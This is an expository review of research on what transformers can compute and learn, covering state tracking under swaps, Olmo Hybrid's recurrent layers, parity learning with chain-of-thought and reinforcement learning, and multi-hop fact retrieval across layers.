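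The task uses five cups because one can then choose A and B so that the leftover rearrangement works as an input to the next gate, and repeat this as often as the circuit requires. With four cups or fewer, repeating it eventually leaves the cups in place whatever the conditions are. Each level of gates makes the series of swaps four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes 4^(log₂ n) = n² swaps, a polynomial number.

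If a fixed transformer could follow five cups through any number of swaps, then TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the impossibility result rests on a conjecture. The result implies only that each fixed transformer fails on some list of swaps when the lists can be arbitrarily long, and it doesn't give the length at which failures begin.

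### A thousand swaps in ten levels

Combining the swaps in pairs is much faster than following them one at a time. Suppose the first four swaps exchange the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. The first two can be worked out without knowing anything about the last two:

| Starting position | After the first pair alone | After the second pair alone | After all four |
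|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The last column comes from looking up the first pair's result in the second pair's column. For example, the first pair moves the cup in position 1 to 3, and the second pair moves whatever is in 3 to 5. With 1,024 swaps, the first level produces 512 summaries, the second 256, and the tenth a single summary of the whole list. Doubling the list adds one level, so a million swaps take about 20.

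A transformer can do this even though every read moves information up a layer. At the first level, each column reads its left neighbour and computes the combined effect of the last two swaps. At the next level, it reads the column two places back and covers four swaps, and at the level after that, it reads the column four places back and covers eight. The feed-forward block combines the rearrangements at each level. Five cups can be arranged in 120 ways, so a table for combining any two rearrangements needs 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Each of GPT-3's feed-forward blocks has 49,152 units, enough for one per entry.

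The theorem therefore rules out very little at real sequence lengths, where few texts contain a thousand consecutive swaps. A 30-layer model can follow about a billion swaps if each level takes one layer, 32,768 if each takes two, and 1,024 if each takes three.

Training may not find the method even when a network has enough layers to use it. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to give the final value of one variable in short programs that update five. The training programs revealed some intermediate values and grew longer on a fixed schedule. The network scored 51% after four updates, 28% after eight, and about 20%, the same as guessing, from 16 onwards. Two levels of pairing cover four updates, so four layers should have been enough even if reading the code took one or two of them. This looks like a failure of training, well short of the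 theorem's limit. Another run could have done better on the short programs, because the paper reports the run that scored best at 128 updates, where even the best score was close to chance.

One possible reason for the difficulty is that pairing requires each attention head to pick out a single earlier column. In *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?*, Vitvitskyi, Araújo and colleagues (2025) studied networks without that selectivity, in which each position averages everything it can read. They measured speed by mixing time, roughly the number of layers before a random walk through the positions has mostly ended at the last one. Sharpness, which they call fidelity, depends on the largest share of the last position's average that an earlier token ever makes up. With 1,024 positions, mixing takes about 1,536 layers if each position reads only itself and its neighbour, but only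 22 if each reads all earlier positions, as in a transformer.

*Feedforward Mixing is as Sharp as it is Slow in Reverse*, a 2026 paper by Tjandra, Wigderson and colleagues, proves that in most common designs the normalized fidelity can't exceed 8/3 of the mixing time, so wiring that spreads information quickly must also blur it. Trained heads can largely escape the bound by concentrating on a few positions. But attention usually starts close to an even average, and training would have to sharpen it onto the right column at every level to discover pairing.

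### Problems without a short summary

Pairing works because any series of swaps, however long, amounts to one of only 120 rearrangements. Most processes can't be summarized so compactly. In a cellular automaton, for example, a row of cells all update at the same time, each according to its own value and its neighbours' values. With two values per cell, a table that combines k updates into one step needs an entry for every pattern of 2k + 1 adjacent cells. Each extra update makes the table four times as large, much as each round doubled the Collatz table.

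Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for many important problems of this kind, wider models and more parallel hardware won't be enough, and that progress requires more steps in sequence. They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input length. Anything else is inherently serial. The five-cup task is therefore parallel in their sense, even though it is (probably) beyond any fixed transformer. Their hypothesis names four families as inherently serial:

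- predicting a later row of a cellular automaton
- predicting where a group of interacting particles will be at a later time
- sequential decision problems, in which each choice affects the next
- answering mathematical questions

With the cups, doubling the number of swaps adds only one level. But if a cellular automaton has no shortcut, doubling the number of updates roughly doubles the number of steps, so a few dozen layers would soon be too few.

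Most complexity theorists believe that some problems ordinary computers solve efficiently are inherently serial, but no one has proved it. Liu and colleagues state as a theorem that transformers can't solve these four families of problems in general. The theorem depends on that unproved belief and on the further assumption that the four families are among the inherently serial problems. The fourth family is the most relevant to language models, but it is also the least well defined, because much depends on which mathematical questions it includes.

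Their opening illustration is also a poor fit. They compare an easy Sudoku, where a solver can fill in several blanks independently, with a hard one, where each blank depends on a long chain of others. A 9 × 9 grid has a fixed size, so a definition about growing inputs doesn't apply to it. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, and Liu and colleagues concede that for problems that hard, total computation may matter more than the number of sequential steps. They also accept that many instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and that a parallel model may score respectably on average without solving the general case.

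Their limit applies to a single forward pass, or any fixed number of them. Recurrent networks, networks that reuse their layers, and transformers that write a chain of thought can all take more steps as the problem gets longer. Diffusion models also refine their output over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues claim to prove that even infinitely many rounds won't let a diffusion model solve an inherently serial problem if the network inside it has a fixed depth.

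### One written step per swap

A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to compute one swap per token. Theorists had already shown that transformers can express NC1-complete tasks this way, using a number of written steps proportional to input length. Proofs about training still covered only tasks within TC0, such as parity, which a transformer can compute in a single pass but rarely learns to compute that way.

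Huang, Wen and colleagues closed part of that gap in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (November 2025). They proved that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to solve NC1-complete state tracking with a chain of thought. Their task, called LEGO, gives the model clauses such as b = +a, c = −b and a = −1, and the model has to work out the variables in order. The harder versions replace the plus and minus signs with rearrangements of several objects. At each step, the model must find the value it wrote last and the clause that applies next, then combine them. One layer is enough because attention can find the value and the clause, and the feed-forward block can combine them.

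The theorem's assumptions are narrow. The model is tiny and has no positional encoding, the usual signal of each token's position, and the data are synthetic. Most importantly, the model trains on correct written steps, so the theorem doesn't show that a model trained on final answers alone would learn to produce such steps.

How well the model solves problems longer than those it trained on depends on the algebra of the task. If exactly one change leads from any state to any other, attention concentrates sharply on the relevant clauses, and the model can solve much longer problems, up to length d^c, where d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If many changes lead from one state to another, irrelevant clauses keep some of the attention, and the model solves problems only up to a fixed multiple of its training length.

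Tracking one ball under five cups is the hard kind, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements take a ball from position 1 to position 3. Tracking all five cups is the easy kind, because only one rearrangement turns a given line-up into another. If the theory carries over to larger models, a model should do better by writing out the whole line-up after each swap, even when the question concerns one cup. The experiments don't test this directly. Their task for the easy kind was a cycle of six states, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length. On the five-object task, accuracy fell soon after the training length.

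Huang and colleagues also proved that the model can extend its own range. It generates solutions at the longest length it can handle, trains on them, and can then solve problems twice as long. Seven rounds take it from 8 swaps to 1,024, and nobody has to supply worked solutions for the longer problems.

### A layer that carries a state along the text

Writing out each step takes a forward pass. The alternative is to change the wiring. A recurrent layer keeps a state that it updates at each token, so information can travel the whole length of the text without leaving the layer. Classical recurrent networks work this way and can easily follow the cups, but they have to process training text one token at a time. Linear recurrent layers avoid most of this sequential processing. Each update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds something to it, and a computer can combine such updates in pairs,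 just as it can combine swaps.

Not every linear layer can follow the cups. Earlier work by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that S4 and Mamba, two models from the best-known family of linear layers, state-space models, stay within TC0 like transformers. S4 applies the same matrix at every token, regardless of which cups moved. Mamba's matrix does depend on the token, but it is diagonal, so it can shrink each entry of the state but can't swap two of them.

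*Limits of Deep Learning* adds that a one-layer state-space model can't apply one function to the result of another over a large domain unless its state is impractically large. Even with a chain of thought, the number of steps it needs grows unfavourably as the composition gets more complex. With finite precision, such models can recognize only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can detect. Tracking the cups is within that last limit, because a machine with 120 states can do it.

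Olmo Hybrid, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix S, which changes at token t according to

S(t) = S(t−1) · α(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

where k and v are the token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, α controls how fast old content fades and β how strongly the layer overwrites it. The layer's output is S(t) multiplied by the token's query. To see how this can swap two items, take k = (1, −1)/√2 and let α and β approach 1. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the two entries. Without the factor of 2, every entry would be ½, and the layer would average the two items and lose track of which was which. In technical terms, the factor lets the matrix have a negative eigenvalue.

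In the test where the transformer's accuracy fell to chance, a four-layer network of these layers answered every question correctly at all lengths up to 128 updates. However, its fixed-size state limits how much it can remember. It scored 68% at looking up one entry in a list of 128 bits, while the transformer was close to perfect. Merrill and colleagues therefore combine the two types of layer, using three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

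They also prove that the mixture can do a task that neither type of layer can do alone, though for transformers the proof relies on the same conjecture as before. The task is to follow five pointers through a series of swaps and then look up the list entry that one of them points to. A recurrent layer can follow the pointers, and an attention layer can do the lookup. In their experiments, the mixed network stayed essentially perfect at 128 swaps, while both pure networks got worse as the lists grew.

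### Does tracking swaps make a better language model?

To test whether this helps with ordinary text, Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer.

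The later results are more mixed. After a second stage of training, the hybrid led in every main category of the evaluation suite. On a test with documents of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the hybrid scored only 76.9 when it used Olmo 3's method of handling token positions, so 8.1 points of the 14.1-point gap came from using a different method. Once both models had learned to write long chains of reasoning, the hybrid did slightly worse on competition mathematics, scoring 55.2 on the 2025 AIME against Olmo 3's 57.6.

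The large comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Olmo Hybrid also had a better data mix, which the institute had developed for its 32-billion-parameter model, and a different learning-rate schedule. A set of smaller runs, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, removes both differences. The researchers fitted the loss of each architecture to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The coefficient B came out at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. Because β is only 0.22, a B that is 12% lower means the same data term with about 1.8 times fewer tokens.

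That result depends on giving all the architectures the same exponents. Letting the exponents vary made the intervals too wide to separate the coefficients. For a training run of 10²² operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

Merrill and colleagues propose an explanation for why a layer that can follow cups should also help with a multiple-choice exam. It builds on an existing theory of scaling, in which predicting text consists of many separate skills and a model learns the common ones first. If the architecture can express a skill, learning it takes a certain number of relevant examples. If it can't, the model has to memorize cases, which takes more examples. A more expressive architecture therefore learns the same skills from less data, which lowers B and leaves the exponent unchanged, as in the measurements. It can even be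 faster at learning skills that both architectures can express, because it uses fewer parameters on the others. The argument is coherent, but most of the conclusion follows from its assumption that inexpressible skills take more examples and parameters. Merrill and colleagues offer it only as a conceptual explanation.

Their own experiments include a better test. They trained versions of the recurrent layer without the factor of 2, which are much worse at tracking swaps. They then measured how well these versions predict the text of standard benchmarks at 1 billion parameters, in bits per byte (lower is better).

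| Layers | Accuracy at 128 updates (small networks) | Bits per byte (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 23% | 0.682 |
| Recurrent only | 100% | 0.677 |
| Recurrent only, without the factor of 2 | 22% | 0.674 |
| Mixed | 100% | 0.669 |
| Mixed, without the factor of 2 | 36% | 0.667 |

Removing the factor ruined performance on long series of updates but made almost no difference to language modelling. At other sizes the factor gave no consistent advantage, although the hybrid with the factor did clearly better at 370 million parameters (0.799 against 0.828). So the ability to follow swaps is probably not what makes the hybrid learn faster.

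The authors acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet might be able to solve some other NC1-complete problems without the factor, which is an open question. To support their explanation, they cite Mamba, whose expressive power is limited to TC0. A mixture of Mamba and attention layers scored 0.698, worse than attention alone at the same size. But Mamba differs from Gated DeltaNet in more than expressive power. The hybrid's advantage may also come partly from smoother training, because gradient spikes became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid.

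## Parity: a function that can be expressed but not easily learned

In the parity problem, a learner sees strings of, for example, 30 random bits, each labelled "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in the same 10 secret positions. It has to predict the labels of new strings. The problem resembles following the cups with only two states, because each 1 among the secret bits flips the answer. A fixed transformer can easily express parity, unlike the five-cup task, but networks that train only on strings and labels usually fail to learn it once there are more than a few secret bits.

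A small network can compute parity because the answer depends only on how many of the secret bits are 1. Call that number c. For three secret bits, the expression

1 − 2[c]₊ + 4[c − 1]₊ − 4[c − 2]₊

equals 1, −1, 1 and −1 as c goes from 0 to 3, where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is one unit of a standard (ReLU) network, and each further secret bit adds one more. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give the general result that one layer of k + 1 units is enough for k secret bits. A transformer can do the same in a single pass, with attention averaging the secret bits and a feed-forward block turning the average into the answer.

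Lack of data isn't the obstacle either. Each labelled string gives a linear equation about which positions are secret, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination can solve these equations with only slightly more examples than there are bits in each string, so about 40 examples are enough for 30-bit strings.

### What an averaged gradient can reveal

The usual explanation for the failure comes from the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. In this model, the learner chooses a function of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all the data, with a small error. It never sees individual examples. The gradient over a very large batch is a list of such averages.

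Such averages reveal little about parity because any two candidate parities are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity over a set S of positions is the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). When we multiply the parities of two different sets, every bit in both sets cancels because its square is 1. The remaining bits are random signs, and their product averages to zero.

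Now take any query. One part of it ignores the label and can't help. The rest has the form y·g(x), where y is the label and g stays between −1 and 1, so its average is the correlation between g and the true parity. Orthogonal functions behave like perpendicular axes, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives

Σ_S (E[g(x) χ_S(x)])² ≤ E[g(x)²] ≤ 1

where E means the average over all strings. However cleverly the learner chooses g, its squared correlations with all the candidates share a total of at most 1.

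There are 30,045,015 ways to choose 10 positions out of 30. The average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/30,045,015, and a typical correlation is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so the learner needs about 30 million examples for the signal to be as large as the noise. With fewer, the gradient points in a more or less random direction. A large laboratory could train on 30 million short strings, but with 20 secret bits out of 60, the learner would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples.

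Learning is more manageable when the number of secret bits is small and fixed. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that gradient descent can learn a parity of k secret bits out of d using about d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three secret bits, doubling the length of the strings roughly quadruples the data needed.

A general version of this argument, from 2017, applies to any differentiable model. If the target is chosen at random from N orthogonal functions, the gradient's variance across targets is at most F²/N, where F bounds the size of the model's own gradients. The same bound holds for deeper networks and for networks with feedback connections, so the difficulty with parity is different from the one with the cups, where extra depth would in principle help.

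### Showing the intermediate parities

Intermediate supervision makes parity easier to learn by dividing one infeasible search into many easy ones. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2025) prove a limit on end-to-end training and show that a one-layer transformer can learn parity when it is trained on the intermediate steps.

The limit on end-to-end training assumes uniform random bits, a randomly chosen secret set, and a number of secret bits proportional to the string's length. The training algorithm receives gradients of the squared loss with small errors, which an adversary may choose. The model must also process each example separately, since comparing examples would allow Gaussian elimination. If there are exponentially many training examples, an algorithm that uses only polynomially many gradients produces a model barely better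 than one that always outputs zero.

Surprisingly, the proven limit is much weaker with polynomially many examples. Different parities are correlated by chance in a smaller sample, so the proof can no longer treat them as orthogonal.

For the positive result, Kim and Suzuki arrange the secret bits in a tree. With eight secret bits, the model first writes the parities of four pairs, then combines those into two, and then into one. At each step it has to learn which two earlier tokens to combine. The theorem makes several assumptions:

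- The number of secret bits is a power of two.
- The training set has slightly more than d² examples, and each includes the correct value at every step.
- The model reads the correct earlier steps during training, not its own attempts (a method called teacher forcing).
- Attention depends only on position and starts out uniform.
- The researchers fix the feed-forward block in advance so that it turns the average of two signs into their product.

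Under these conditions, a single gradient update with a very large step size is enough.

It works because the right pair is easy to detect. The product of the two correct inputs and the correct result is 1 in every example, while for a wrong pair the product is 1 or −1 at random. Over 100,000 examples, the products add up to 100,000 for the right pair and typically to a few hundred, positive or negative, for a wrong one. Each step also has few pairs to consider, at most 4,371 when 32 of 64 bits are secret, whereas the whole problem has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible secret sets.

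In another version by Kim and Suzuki, the model builds on its own earlier steps, whether or not they are correct. Training then takes log₂ k updates and needs extra mechanisms, including a filter that blanks out a step while the steps below it are still uninformative. The loss still compares every step with the correct value, so this is also intermediate supervision.

The proven gap between the two kinds of training is smaller than it first appears. With d¹⁵ training examples, end-to-end training provably needs more than about d gradients, ignoring constants, while training that shows the model the steps needs one. For 64-bit strings (d = 64), d¹⁵ is about 10²⁷ examples. The proven gap is exponential in d only if the number of examples is also exponential in d.

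Their experiments are more convincing. They trained small transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with up to 32 secret bits. The model solved the task with teacher forcing, and so did the version with the filter. A model that built on its own steps without a filter got better at the intermediate steps but never at the final answer, because the last step is useless until all the earlier ones are right.

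The model trained end-to-end learned nothing, even though it had enough serial depth: it applied its layer 31 times before answering, once for each step of the solution. An ordinary multilayer transformer did no better. Both failed because they received no training signal for the intermediate results.

### How much depends on the starting weights

Gradient descent can still learn parity if the network starts with suitable weights. In 2020, Abbe and Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* that a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn, including parity. The network's starting weights encode a program and don't depend on the secret set. Each training step uses one example, and the resulting weight changes serve as the program's memory, so the network can carry out Gaussian elimination as it trains.

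The construction still works if small random errors disturb the weights, but not if each gradient averages over a large enough batch. A single example's label gives one bit of information about the secret set, but most of that information cancels out in a large average. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that nobody would train a network this way in practice. But the result means that a proof that training fails has to assume something about noise, batch size or starting weights.

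The failure is easy to reproduce in ordinary training, which starts with random weights. In an earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated images of a 13 × 13 grid with each square black or white at random. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 of them to classify images by whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Linear algebra could have solved the problem, since there are only 169 unknowns.

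The orthogonality argument doesn't explain this result. It shows that a learner must fail on some parity, or on a randomly chosen one, but here the target was always the parity of all the squares. A statistical query learner built for this one function can output it without making any queries.

Shoshani and Shamir explain why a single fixed parity is hard to learn. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Gaussian starting weights, random noise at every training step, and a loss that measures only how well the output correlates with the label. Each unit's gradient depends on the correlation between the parity and whether that unit is switched on. For random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), where k is the number of bits in the parity. The gradients are therefore tiny almost everywhere, so the noise makes the weights follow a random walk.

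The theorem's constants are loose. With 1,000 units, strings of 2,000 bits, a noise level of 1 and 10,000 training steps, it applies only when there are at least 1,824 secret bits. Real networks fail with far fewer, so the theorem accounts for the trend but not for the number of secret bits at which training starts to fail.

The Gaussian start matters a great deal. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the parity of all the bits if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. A unit with such weights adds up d terms, each +1 or −1, so its total is d − 2m, where m is the number of positions at which the bit and the weight differ. The parity of m matches the parity of the whole string, apart from a flip that depends only on the weights. The information is therefore in every unit from the start, and the output layer only has to extract it. With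 a suitable activation function, about d² units and one gradient step are enough.

With Gaussian initial weights and noisy gradients, the same kind of network stays at chance accuracy for any polynomial number of steps. Adding Gaussian noise of size about 1/d to the ±1 weights does not prevent learning. But the ±1 initialization works only if the parity covers all the bits, or all but a fixed number. If it leaves out half of them, the total mixes the parity's bits with irrelevant ones. Earlier work showed that large-batch training with limited precision then fails from any initialization that treats the input positions alike.

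Uniform random bits are also a special case. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) describes a non-uniform input distribution for which the first gradient step is large for the secret bits and negligible for the rest. For a simpler example, suppose each of the 30 bits is 0 nine times out of ten. Written as a sign (+1 for 0, −1 for 1), each bit averages 0.8. Multiplying the label by a secret bit leaves a product of nine signs, which averages 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.134, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of eleven, which averages 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086. The difference is about 260 times the correlation of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the uniform case, and a few thousand examples would be enough to detect it. Real text is not made of uniform random bits, so the parity bounds are a poor guide to how hard most language tasks are.

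### What the written steps contribute

Showing the steps could help because each example then contains more information, or because gradient descent can use the information more easily. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) propose a measure of the first effect based on how often the nearest wrong hypothesis would produce both the same steps and the same answer as the right one. The less often this happens, the fewer examples a learner needs to rule out wrong hypotheses.

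For parity, the steps give no advantage by this measure in the worst case. Suppose the steps are running parities over the secret bits in order. A candidate set that differs from the secret set only in its last member produces the same steps up to the final answer, which then differs half the time. An example therefore rules out that candidate with probability one half, whether or not it includes the steps. So the large benefit in Kim and Suzuki's experiments comes almost entirely from making the search easier. This fits with the fact that Gaussian elimination succeeds using the answers alone.

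Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They bound the error an idealized learner makes on new strings when computing the parity of all T bits. This learner fits the training data perfectly, and its weights are no larger, and no more sensitive to small disturbances, than those of a transformer they built by hand. The bound grows in proportion to T if training includes the running parities, but exponentially in T if training uses only the final answers.

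These are upper limits on the error, so a high value doesn't prove that a model will do badly. The growth is linear only if one ignores terms in the exponent that also depend on T. The result also doesn't show whether gradient descent would find such a solution, and the paper's own training runs suggest it often wouldn't. On functions built from parities over 20 positions, the largest parities a small transformer learned in one pass covered five bits, and those took many times longer to learn than smaller ones.

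### Finding the steps from final answers

So far someone has always supplied the correct steps, but reinforcement learning on outcomes might make that unnecessary. The model generates its own steps and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A method called policy gradient then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely.

If the model has no useful behavior to start from, parity is again hard to learn. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that when only the final answer is rewarded, the policy gradient contains negligible information about which bits matter. As in the supervised case, the proof bounds how much the gradient varies from one target to another.

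Success may also be too rare to learn from. If a solution needs 20 two-way choices and all of them must be right, a model that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times. As *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, it then scores attempt i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

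where R is the reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The same thing happens if every attempt succeeds. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports such a case with four-layer transformers on a problem closely related to the cups. After supervised training on written steps had brought them to perfect accuracy, reinforcement learning left them unchanged, so the researchers had to begin it earlier, while the models still made mistakes.

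One remedy is to reveal part of the solution and let the model complete the rest. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) applies this to a task made up of many parities, on which supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning fails. In one case, revealing a bit turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two, which cuts the data needed from roughly the square of the input length to roughly the input length. Someone who knows the solution must still supply the revealed steps, though the model needs fewer of them as training proceeds.

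A few demonstrations may be enough if the model already imitates them sometimes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity with training text in which most examples give only the bits and the answer, and a small share also write out the steps. A model trained on that mixture will sometimes write the steps itself. One of the paper's methods keeps only the model's correct attempts and trains it on them again. If the model starts out writing the steps 1% of the time and is always right when it does, while its short answers are right half the time, each round doubles the odds of writing the steps. They rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven rounds, and after 14 rounds the model writes the steps more than 99% of the time. This calculation is idealized, but it shows how quickly rewarding correct answers can spread an existing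 habit. If the model never writes the steps, the method can't teach it to, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one setting the model needs no demonstrations. The input lists the arrows of two separate chains in scrambled order, then gives a starting point, and the model has to name the end of the chain that contains it. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as is usually conjectured, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for chains of every length, but a single-layer transformer can do it by writing one point at a time.

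The reward depends only on the final answer, and several strategies earn it, such as moving back and forth along the right chain until the model reaches the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient still leads to the efficient strategy of following the arrows one by one, if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. The model then also solves longer problems than those it trained on. Without enough of these short problems, even exponentially long training leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

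Short problems matter because they connect the reward to individual steps. If the starting point is next to the end, one correct step earns the reward, and an untrained model takes that step fairly often. If the end is far away, a model that moves at random and sometimes jumps between chains is about equally likely to finish at either end, whatever its first step was, so the reward provides no information about whether that step was good.

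The theorem covers a single layer of simplified attention, without the usual softmax, and a model that can write only points on the chains. That last restriction removes most of the search, because the model doesn't have to learn which kind of token to write. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen language models on mathematical problems and report that the effect of easy examples carried over. But those models had already been trained on a lot of worked mathematics, so the experiments don't show a model inventing written reasoning from nothing. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a survey from 2026, also mentions theoretical limits on this kind of training that depend on the starting model.

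*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* goes further and argues that reinforcement learning selects among things a language model can already do rather than teaching it new ones. Its evidence is that the useful changes are concentrated at a small fraction of token positions in models trained with three different algorithms. The result on chains suggests that this distinction between selecting and teaching is too sharp. There, training only strengthens a step the model already sometimes takes, yet the model ends up solving chains it could almost never solve before.

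## Chaining stored facts: data and layers needed per hop

Finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two lookups, or hops. The first finds that Dallas is in Texas, and the second finds that the capital of Texas is Austin. Ran-Milo and colleagues used chains whose links were all listed in the prompt. Here the prompt lists neither fact, so the network has to retrieve both from its weights, and the first retrieval has to finish before the second can begin.

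The order matters because each layer has its own weights, so a stored fact has a location. Suppose a 30-layer model works out by layer 12 that the state is Texas. Researchers call this intermediate result the bridge entity, and only layers 13 and above can use it. If the weights linking Texas to Austin are in layers 5 to 10, the result arrives too late. The same model could answer "What is the capital of Texas?", because the word "Texas" enters at the first layer. It could also answer the two-hop question if it could write "Texas" down first. But to answer that question in a single forward pass, it needs another copy of the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, stored above layer 12.

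### Ten times the data for each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training a network needs to chain facts in this way. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor", and divided the people into five tiers of 100. Each relation links each person to a random person in the next tier.

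They then trained a 12-layer network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, starting from random weights. The training text included every fact on its own ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and a sample of questions with their final answers ("Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"). The test questions combined the same facts in new ways, and the network had to give the answer as its next token.

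| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | none tried | 20,000 (99.9% correct) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9%) | 200,000 (94.6%) |
| 4 | 16 million | 1 million (6.3%) | 2 million (100%) |

The network can therefore learn to chain four facts without writing out intermediate steps. The four-hop network was trained on only an eighth of the questions, so it isn't memorizing them. But each extra hop required ten times as many training questions.

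Yao and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three points on a coarse grid are limited evidence for that, and the two-hop figure may be too high because they tried nothing smaller than 20,000 questions. A second world, with 250 people and 10 relations, gives some support. The requirement there rose from 4,000 questions to 20,000 to 80,000, a factor of five and then four. Halving the number of relations roughly halved the factor by which each added hop multiplied the requirement, as expected if the requirement depends on the number of ways to combine relations.

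In another experiment that supports this, they built four-hop questions in which the first two relations were always the same, and 20,000 of these were enough to learn the task. They conclude that the data needed depends much more on the number of combinations than on the number of facts in the chain. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because a network can learn two fixed relations as a single lookup from one person to another, which leaves three hops. Still, ordinary three-hop questions needed ten times as much data, so the number of combinations clearly matters.

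Larger networks, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same amounts of data in the smaller world. Starting from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text didn't help either. These were single runs, but they give no sign that scale removes the problem.

### One more layer per hop

Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks in the smaller world to find out how many layers the task needs, using amounts of data that had been enough for 12-layer networks.

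| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The networks needed three, four and five layers to get above 90%. More data might have brought some of the shallower ones above 90% too, so the table doesn't show that they can't express the task.

The activations in a trained 12-layer network are consistent with this. The researchers trained probes to identify each entity in a four-hop chain from the activations at each layer and token. The last token before the answer was the only one where the probes could identify all four entities.

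One experiment tested whether the network uses the bridge entities by patching the last token's activation with one from a question that differed in a single entity of the chain. Changing the first entity affected the answer most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities had their effect in higher layers. So the answer depends on the bridge entities, and the network looks them up in order, from lower layers to higher ones.

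They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers. In their questions the relations come before the name, so the columns for the relations finish without any information about the person. Whatever the later columns learn about the relations has to pass through attention, which has a limited capacity. For some sets of relations this gives

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits per activation, d the vector width and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the person in the question. For GPT-2's smallest design at 16 bits, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound permits a single layer for any chain shorter than that. The theorem is correct but it provides no practical support for one layer per hop. The evidence for that is the table, and it covers three lengths of chain.

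### What a curriculum saves

Real training text contains easy questions as well as hard ones. Yao and colleagues therefore trained the network on a curriculum of two-hop questions first, then two-hop and three-hop questions together, and finally all three kinds.

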